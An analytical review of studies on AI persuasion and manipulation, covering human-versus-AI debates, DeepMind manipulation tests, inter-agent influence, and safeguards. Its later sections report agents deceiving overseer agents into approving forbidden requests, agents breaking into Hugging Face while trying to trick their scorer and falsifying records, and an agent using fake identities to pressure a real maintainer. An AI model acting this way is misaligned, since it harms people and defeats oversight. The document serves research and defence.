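*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes three experiments on political attitudes, with 16,088 conversations and 4,055 participants, and a fourth on donations. In the first three, participants rated a policy stance before and after talking to an AI system or a person, without knowing which. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by providing information. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic.

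The human persuaders included random survey workers, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

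The table gives shifts on the 100-point agreement scale, with 95% intervals in brackets. The middle column compares each human group with the neutral chat.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
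| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The figure of 4.1 for coached debaters uses only the AI conversations from the same experiment. Calculated the same way, AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points. The coaching was eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters themselves improved by only 1.0 point (−0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance.

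One result has a yes-or-no outcome, like many of the simulations. Among people who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. The odds ratios in favour of AI are between 1.8 and 2.9.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had already linked the number of such claims to persuasion in experiments with 76,977 participants.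 But the restriction changed both reply length and delay, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The result also may not apply to spoken conversations, which canvassers usually have.

In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same stances again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger (0.5 to 2.4). Some effects may fade more slowly. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Their belief fell by about 21%, and the effect persisted after two months. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because nobody measured the political attitudes at two months or the conspiracy beliefs at ten.

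### Real donations

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people talked to Claude Opus 4.6, talked to one of 18 canvassers, or had a neutral chat. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. The researchers told the model to explain what individual donations achieve.

Compared with the neutral chat, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6), a difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). The paper describes the model as more than three times as effective, which is the ratio of 21.3 to 6.6. This ratio is much less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from very small to more than half of the model's.

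The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the model than with the canvassers, not three times as high. Most of the difference in donations came from larger gifts, since donors gave 12.9 pence more on average after talking to the model.

About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and could donate again. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, and the difference between them was 1.4 pence (−2.2 to 5.0). The experiment therefore shows that a model can influence an immediate choice about a small sum, but it did not test decisions about larger amounts, such as someone's savings.

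### An odds ratio from debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 900 people to short debates with either another person or GPT-4. The participants lived in the United States, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* In half of the conditions, the opponent received personal details about the participant, which Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* lists as age, sex, ethnicity, employment and political affiliation.

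When GPT-4 had the personal details, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person (odds ratio 1.81, 95% interval 1.26 to 2.61). The increase in probability depends on how often people would have agreed more with a human opponent. The starting rates in this table are hypothetical.

| Rate with a human opponent | Rate with GPT-4 and personal details | Range from the interval |
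|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 24% to 39% |
| 30% | 44% | 35% to 53% |
| 50% | 64% | 56% to 72% |

The last row explains the study's best-known figure, that GPT-4 was more persuasive "64.4% of the time". This figure is the odds ratio divided by the odds ratio plus 1 (1.812/2.812). It applies only to pairs of debates in which one opponent was more persuasive than the other. Scimex's summary omits this condition. If 40% of the pairs were ties, for instance, GPT-4 would have been more persuasive in 39% of all pairs and the human in 21%.

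The trial doesn't show that the personal details made the difference. The original paper reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with them than without, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge in *Author Correction* (2026) that this was a calculation error. The corrected odds ratio is 1.49, with an interval from 0.97 to 2.28, which includes 1, so the difference isn't significant. Dividing 1.81 by 1.49 gives an odds ratio of about 1.2 for GPT-4 without personal details against a human. That comparison wasn't significant either in the study's working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024).

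GPT-4 beat human opponents when given personal details, but the trial was too small to establish how much the details helped. Other evidence is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* cites an experiment in which messages that GPT-4 tailored to up to nine personal attributes worked no better on average than a well-written generic message.

### Google DeepMind's tests of manipulation

In these experiments, a change of opinion counts the same whether the persuader gave good reasons or tricked the person. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and lets the person weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the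 facts. Deception, which deliberately causes a false belief, is one kind of manipulation.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, a choice between two invented investment funds or a choice between two invented health supplements. The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. In one version of the prompt, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the other they told it not to deceive the participant or make up information.

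A comparison group read cards whose arguments also favoured one side. The study's odds ratios compare the model with these cards, so an odds ratio of 1 means the model was as persuasive as the cards, not that it had no effect.

The next table shows how many of the participants who initially leaned against the model's goal changed sides. The percentages are calculated from the published counts and odds ratios.

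| Topic | Cards | Model told not to deceive | Model told to manipulate | Odds ratio, told not to deceive | Odds ratio, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |

The largest odds ratio in the study, 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21), is for people who were neutral or already preferred the fund that the model promoted. Among them, 17% with the cards and 49% with the manipulative prompt moved at least half of the remaining distance towards putting all their money in that fund. The second share is about 2.9 times the first, not 4.8 times as the odds ratio might suggest.

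Effects on behaviour were smaller. With the manipulative prompt, 62% of participants in the investment task risked part of a real bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% after the cards (odds ratio 1.52, 1.28 to 1.81). The differences for political donations (15% against 12%) and for giving up part of the bonus for a trial of a supplement (11% against 10%) could be due to chance. The researchers measured everything in one session, so they don't know how long the changes lasted.

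The cards are a demanding baseline, but they differ from the model in more than content. People can ask questions in a conversation, which may have helped them with the technical details of investing. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain the model's weak results on health. Adding a third group that talks to a model giving balanced information would separate the effect of conversation from that of the model's hidden goal.

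Outcomes in India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. But these comparisons combine the model and card groups, so they may only show that people in one country change their answers more readily, whatever they read.

### Whether manipulative tactics worked

In the policy conversations, another language model searched Gemini's messages for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of messages with the manipulative prompt and in 8.8% with the other prompt. More manipulation did not reliably produce more persuasion, however. The two prompts changed the minds of 49% and 46% of people, a difference that could easily be chance. The manipulative prompt did work significantly better in the health task and for strengthening existing preferences about investments, but Akbulut and colleagues counted the tactics only in the policy conversations.

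People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The model may resort to fear and guilt when someone is already resisting, so this doesn't show that those tactics backfire. The counts are also approximate, because the model that labelled the tactics got about 95% of clear-cut examples right but agreed with human labels on only 57% of a harder set.

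In the debater and canvasser experiments, an automated system extracted the factual claims from the conversations and checked them against web sources. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false, as the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

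Two persuaders could thus get the same score, one by being accurate and the other by making things up. Counting false claims would not fully solve this problem, because a model can repeat an error without trying to deceive anyone and can manipulate someone with a true statement, for example by dwelling on a rare side effect to frighten them.

It would help to ask participants to rate their opinion a third time, after telling them which claims were false and which tactics the model had used. If a change in opinion then disappears, it probably depended on the false claims or tactics. A change that remains is harder to interpret, since participants may have had other good reasons for it or may be reluctant to reverse themselves.

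### Chatbots and toxic Reddit users

Most of this research uses paid volunteers. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) instead invited people who had recently posted a toxic comment in one of seven Reddit communities. Moderators or their automatic filters had removed each comment, and a classifier had given it a high toxicity score. About 12% of those invited agreed to take part, which gave 893 unpaid participants.

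The experiment ran in two waves between August 2023 and April 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first wave, one chatbot tried to help people understand why their comment was inappropriate, another told stories about the harm toxic comments do, and another explained the community's norms. Many users found these chatbots condescending. The second wave had a more casual chatbot, which opened by asking either what makes an online conversation productive or whether the person had ever behaved online in a way they weren't proud of. Each wave also had a randomly assigned control group that agreed to take part but had no conversation.

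The researchers compared each person's Reddit comments in the four weeks before the removal with those in the four weeks after it. They also recorded whether moderators removed another comment and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account. The table compares everyone assigned to a chatbot with the control group.

| Outcome | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average toxicity score, in standard deviations | −0.09 (−0.32 to 0.15) | +0.05 (−0.13 to 0.22) |
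| Change in share of toxic comments, in standard deviations | −0.04 (−0.28 to 0.19) | +0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20) |
| Had another comment removed, in percentage points | −2.4 (−13.2 to 8.4) | +0.2 (−8.0 to 8.5) |
| Account suspended, in percentage points | Not measured | −0.8 (−6.3 to 4.6) |

Every interval includes zero, and none of the five chatbots had a significant effect by itself. Given these intervals, a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Some people assigned to a chatbot never answered its first question, which would make any effect look smaller. The typical conversation had only three messages from each side.

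The conversations often seemed to go well. In the second wave, 34% contained some self-reflection, up from 12% in the first, and 11% contained some hostility, down from 29%. Some users thanked the chatbot or promised to be less toxic. But people who reflected on their behaviour didn't change it measurably more than those who didn't. A researcher who judged success by reading transcripts, as in the guard and prisoner experiment, might well have concluded that the second-wave chatbots worked.

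The experiment doesn't test whether toxicity spreads from agents to people, because all the chatbots were polite. Testing that would require exposing people to toxic messages from an agent and then measuring how they write to others.

### Whether simulated targets predict people

The direct way to test whether agents can stand in for people is to give both the same persuasive messages and compare how much each group's opinions change. Breum and colleagues came close to doing this, but their workers only compared the arguments that had persuaded the simulated Skeptic.

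Akbulut and colleagues ran their policy conversations with real people and with simulated participants. The prompts for the simulated participants set their expertise and how strongly they resisted advice. The study compared how the persuader behaved with each group, but not how far each group changed its position. The share of messages with a manipulative tactic was at least roughly twice as high with simulated participants as with real people.

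| Prompt | With real people | With simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Told not to deceive | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants converse. But they could also prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would read its messages, which may explain part of the gap. Using identical prompts with both groups would show whether it does. If the gap remained, tests with simulated participants would overstate how often real users encounter manipulation.

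Other comparisons are less direct. The Skeptic responded more to expressions of trust and support than to factual knowledge, whereas among people the number of factual claims strongly predicted persuasion. In Fidone and colleagues' simulation of Reddit, personalized warnings reduced toxicity by up to 8%, while Foote and colleagues detected no reduction among real Reddit users. The experiment on real users was too imprecise to exclude a change of that size, so the two results are compatible. In its second wave, for instance, the interval for removed comments includes a relative fall of about 14%.

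A proper test would separate two kinds of error. Researchers could measure the average shift that each message causes in simulated targets and in people, and fit the line

human shift = *a* + *b* × simulated shift

Suppose that three messages move simulated targets by 30, 20 and 10 points and people by 6, 4 and 2. Then *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.2. The simulation exaggerates every effect fivefold but ranks the messages correctly, so researchers could still use it to choose a message to try on people. If the same messages instead moved people by 2, 4 and 6 points, *b* would be −0.2, and researchers who relied on the simulation would choose the worst message.

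Conversations are harder to compare than fixed messages, because a persuader adapts to each reply and no two targets receive the same text. One solution is to show a model the transcript of a real conversation and the person's first rating, then ask it to predict the second. The person's replies might reveal the second rating, so the model should also predict it from the persuader's messages alone. Both predictions require transcripts, but the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the experiments with debaters and canvassers, doesn't allow the researchers to share most of theirs, because they contain personal data and someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

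If simulated targets predict people poorly, a message that fails on agents may still persuade people, so a test on agents can't show that the message is safe to send. Searching thousands of messages for the one that works best on a simulated target would be especially misleading. That message might work only because of a quirk of the model, such as a tendency to agree with any statement in its prompt, and have no effect on people.

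## What the results imply for manipulation and misuse

Persuasive or abusive agents could do harm in at least four ways. One agent might talk another into an action its owner would not want. A person might use agents to manipulate or harass people. An agent with authority might become abusive without being told to. And someone might test messages on simulated audiences before sending them to people. The evidence for the first two is fairly strong when a prompt tells the agent to manipulate, but much weaker for the other two.

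### When one agent talks another into something

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the first route in offices rather than a prison. One agent asked an overseer agent to approve a plan for handling personal data, a piece of code or a research report. The overseer had a written policy to apply, and the researchers designed every request to have grounds for rejection. They prompted the requesting agent to win approval by persuasion, deception or coercion (threats and imposed costs). In the baseline runs, they didn't prompt it to influence the overseer.

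| Instruction | Rise in approvals, all runs | Rise when the agent followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 points | 17.7 points |
| Deceive | 31.2 points | 35.5 points |
| Coerce | 5.7 points | 15.0 points |

The middle column is more reliable than the last, because the last drops runs according to how the agent behaved. But the paper acknowledges a flaw in both. A baseline run ended at the overseer's first decision, while in the other runs the agent could send four messages and so try again after a rejection. An overseer that approves 5% of bad requests by chance and decides four times independently will approve at least once in 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 18.5%, of runs, a rise of 13.5 percentage points even if the agent has no influence on it.

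The coercion runs suggest that the real distortion is smaller, because they also allowed repeated attempts but approvals rose by only 5.7 points. If the threats didn't put overseers off, and overseers had as many chances to approve in these runs, the extra chances account for at most 5.7 points. That leaves at least 13 points attributable to persuasion and 25 to deception. Testing a baseline agent that politely repeats its request for the same number of turns would show how much the extra chances matter.

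An agent told to deceive can get another agent to approve what its policy forbids, but these runs don't show how often agents try this without being told. On Moltbook, people can give agents that instruction. *When Agents Talk* sorted the malicious posts there into 74 classes and warns that a few people could exploit the trust of many agents at once.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents with real tools can give in to such requests. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had email accounts, files and a shared chat server. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information or passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In other cases, agents rejected the manipulation. The researchers looked for failures and reported case studies, so their results don't show how often these failures happen.

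### Whether messages persuaded agents to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

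Some of the 1,200 agents were not active when the attack took place, so 700 out of 1,200 should not be read as a persuasion rate of 58%. Of the 533 that were using the message board at that time, over 90% joined. Neither figure has a comparison group, because the investigators' records cover only agents that used the board.

The agents' written reasoning points to a shared goal more than to persuasion. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and were already looking for ways to trick the program they believed would score their work. The investigators had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in information about the scorer, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help other agents. These labels overlap, and the investigators didn't check them in detail.

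Participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents on the board after one agent reported a way in. But the agents who joined may already have wanted what the attack offered and only learned from the message how to get it. An OpenAI researcher also noted that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, so some may have treated their peers' requests as instructions. The incident therefore shows that messages spread word of an opportunity and helped agents coordinate, but not that arguments persuaded them to join.

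There is better evidence of persuasion in how agents recruited others for experiments that could ruin the recruit's own task. One agent tried to delay such an experiment by two hours, but apparently went through with it after another pressed it to keep its promise. It believed it had already been disqualified, so it may have thought it had little to lose. Messages could also prevent harm. When one agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent didn't send the email.

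A controlled version would use a sealed copy of the environment with no real targets. Some agents would learn of the opportunity from a plain notice, some from a peer that also urged them to join, and the rest would not learn of it. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of persuasion, and comparing the first and last would measure the effect of the information.

### When people use agents against people

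The experiments on people show that a model with a hidden goal can shift opinions and choices, at least for a while. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds that people chose an inferior option five- to eightfold. If 20% would otherwise have chosen it, the share would rise to between 56% and 67%. The participants still rated the advisers as helpful, so user complaints may not reveal this kind of manipulation.

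A campaign outside the laboratory also has to get people to talk. When Foote and colleagues invited Reddit users to chat with a bot, about 12% agreed. If a conversation shifts opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale and 12% of the people contacted take part, the average shift among everyone contacted is 1.2 points. Agents cost less than human staff, so an operator could make up for this by contacting many more people. A field experiment that counts everyone contacted, including those who never reply, would give a much better estimate of the danger than another study of paid volunteers.

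The evidence on harassment is about how easily abusive messages can be produced. Models often write abuse when a prompt asks for it, and the floods of spam on Moltbook show how quickly one operator can publish thousands of posts. None of the experiments on people exposed them to an abusive agent, so they don't show how such messages affect their targets. Deliberately harassing volunteers would be hard to justify, so researchers would probably have to study these effects through confirmed complaints on real platforms.

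People may also face manipulation that nobody requested. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a case from its own cybersecurity tests. The agent's task was to solve a security challenge, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by creating several fake identities and using them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

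AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in ten runs. Nine of those runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, or 21% of its 43 runs, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21% is not the rate at which Mythos 5 manipulates people, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, and some actions did not target a person.

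The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents also overstepped in runs without the error. The case shows that a model can try to manipulate a real person in pursuit of an unrelated goal, but one refusal is little evidence of how often such attempts would succeed. Repeating the task with the filters on, a solvable challenge and simulated maintainers would show how much each condition contributed.

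### Whether authority makes an agent abusive

The main evidence for the third route is the toxic messages that guards with blank personas sent in the prison simulation. In the February 2026 interview, Campedelli called this perhaps the more relevant of his team's findings, because it suggests that roles and hierarchy alone can lead to abuse. He said there is "no need for alarm", but that researchers should find out which conditions produce toxicity and develop safeguards, such as built-in moderation, before anyone uses such agents where the stakes are high.

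The guard agent may be hostile because language models learn from text that includes many stories about cruel prison guards, not because the agent has authority. If so, its hostility is little evidence of how an office assistant that approves holiday requests would behave. The design can't rule this out, because it never separates the hierarchy from the prison. Naming the Stanford experiment in the prompts made little difference to toxicity, but the word "prison" may be enough to evoke those stories.

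Defenders of the simulation can answer that deployed agents, such as office assistants, also play roles written for them. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested run on OpenClaw, like most agents on Moltbook, and take their personas from files that the agents can rewrite.

This answer is right about how such agents work, but it doesn't show that an office role leads to abuse. A model that follows familiar stories may well be polite as an office assistant, because most office assistants in its training data are polite. Smith and colleagues show that agents instructed to manipulate others also do so in office roles. The researchers gave the overseer agents authority, but measured whether these agents approved requests, not whether they became abusive.

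A test that separates the story from the hierarchy needs four pairings, all with blank personas and no mention of Stanford.

| Setting | One agent has power | Equals |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | Guard and prisoner | Two prisoners |
| Office | Manager and assistant | Two colleagues |

In each setting, one agent would ask for something of similar importance. People who don't know the study's purpose would label the messages, since a classifier may flag ordinary prison vocabulary. Suppose abusive messages make up 20% of the guard's conversations and 12% of those between prisoners. If the office figures are 9% and 1%, power adds 8 points in both settings, and the hierarchy is a good explanation. If they are 1% and 1%, power adds nothing there, and the sceptic is right about offices. The test would need several wordings and models, for the same reasons as the original experiment. Campedelli's team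 plans similar work, including negotiations between an agent that wants information and one that protects it.

Even if the sceptic is right, role-play can harm real people. AISI could not establish to what extent its agent believed it was in a fictional scenario, but the maintainer it pressured was real either way. Whether an agent is following a story still matters for predicting when it will cause harm.

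### Choosing messages with simulated audiences

The fourth route is the most speculative. Someone could write a thousand versions of a message, try them on agents playing voters or customers, and send people only the best one. This works only if messages that persuade the agents also tend to persuade people, and none of the studies here tested the same messages on both. Campedelli and colleagues cite research suggesting that simulated people may not represent real people faithfully, may vary less than they do, and may reproduce stereotypes.

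A simple model shows how much depends on the missing number. Let *r* be the correlation between a message's effect on the agents and its effect on people, and *σ* the standard deviation of the messages' effects on people. If both effects follow a bell curve, sending the message that scores best on the agents gains, on average,

*r* × *σ* × *E*<sub>*N*</sub>

compared with sending a random message. Here *E*<sub>*N*</sub> is the expected maximum of *N* random draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 2.5 for 100 messages and 3.2 for 1,000. With *σ* at 2 points on a 100-point scale and *r* at 0.3, the gain is 1.5 points for 100 messages and 1.9 for 1,000. With *r* at 0.8 and 100 messages it is 4 points, and with *r* at zero there is no gain at all. Better agents would therefore help a manipulator more than a longer list of messages.

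To estimate *r*, researchers need a random sample of messages, not just those that did well with the agents. They should also compare the simulation with testing a few messages on a small number of real people, which a manipulator can already do. If the small test works equally well, simulated audiences add little to the risk beyond secrecy and speed.

### What the rules cover

Article 5 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies if a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

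This wording fits the second route best. It protects people, so it doesn't seem to cover one agent's deception of another unless the deception also distorts a person's behaviour. Nor does it seem to cover abuse that changes nobody's decision. Testing messages on simulated voters distorts no real person's behaviour, although sending the winning message to real voters might. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models (2025) also requires developers that sign it to assess harmful manipulation as one of four named systemic risks.

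In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, leaving it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. None of these four texts sets a threshold based on how often one agent persuades another in a simulation, so an odds ratio like the prison experiment's 9.31 would not trigger any of them.

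### What safeguards have achieved in tests

Moderating messages is the best-supported safeguard, but the evidence covers only toxicity. Wang and colleagues compared several safeguards in discussions between Llama-3.1-8B agents. The table shows how much toxicity a hostile first agent added to the other agents' messages, with reductions calculated from the published averages.

| Safeguard | Added toxicity | Reduction |
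|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | |
| Filter each finished message | 0.061 | 53% |
| Train the model to answer toxic messages civilly | 0.061 | 54% |
| Clean the shared memory only | 0.081 | 38% |
| Clean the transcript only | 0.031 | 76% |
| Clean the transcript and the memory | 0.011 | 92% |
| Clean both and train the model | 0.006 | 95% |

Cleaning what agents read works better than checking only what they write. But the results may overstate how well the safeguards work, because the same classifier, Detoxify, filtered the messages and measured the outcome. An insult that Detoxify misses would pass the filter and also count as harmless in the results. Having people rate a sample of the cleaned discussions would show how much abuse remains.

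A filter for manipulation is much harder to build. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), two researchers who labelled manipulative tactics in 100 replies agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.35 to 0.49), and a language model hardly agreed with them at all (0.01 to 0.11). This was a small pilot, but a filter with such low agreement would miss many manipulative messages or block many honest ones. Checking specific claims against documents may be more practical, especially since deception had the largest effect on the overseers in the office experiments.

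Changing an agent's persona can have large effects, but not all of them are good. In the prison simulation, respectful guards were far less toxic than abusive ones, but also far more likely to grant the prisoner's request. An agent that protects confidential data needs to be both polite and hard to persuade. Its prompt could ask for a courteous manner and set strict rules about what it may release, but the prison experiment did not vary manner and firmness separately. A persona also offers little protection if the agent can rewrite it.

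Limits on memory had the smallest effect in the table, and they also deprive the agent of information it may need. They are even less effective if agents can store notes elsewhere. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents passed their findings to others as their own runs were ending, so the group still had the findings after those runs ended. A memory limit would have to cover shared files and message boards as well as each agent's own summary.

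Nobody has measured the effect of monitoring across agents in a controlled comparison, but the two incidents show the problems it must handle. AISI's agents were active from 25 July until 28 July, when a general security system flagged unusual traffic. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour, so the delay came from slow detection rather than a slow response. It now plans to monitor its tests while they run.

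Large numbers of agents also produce more text than human monitors can read. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in computing credits on AI systems to help them analyse some 1,300 transcripts, and found that these systems often made errors. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. Agents also didn't report each other. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so.

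If the monitor is a language model, other agents may try to persuade it. Smith and colleagues tested overseers of this kind, which approved far more bad requests after talking to a deceptive agent. One simple precaution would be to have the monitor read the evidence and decide once, without talking to the agent under review, and to send any appeal to a person. The office experiments could test this by adding a group of overseers that see the agent's arguments but can't be asked again.
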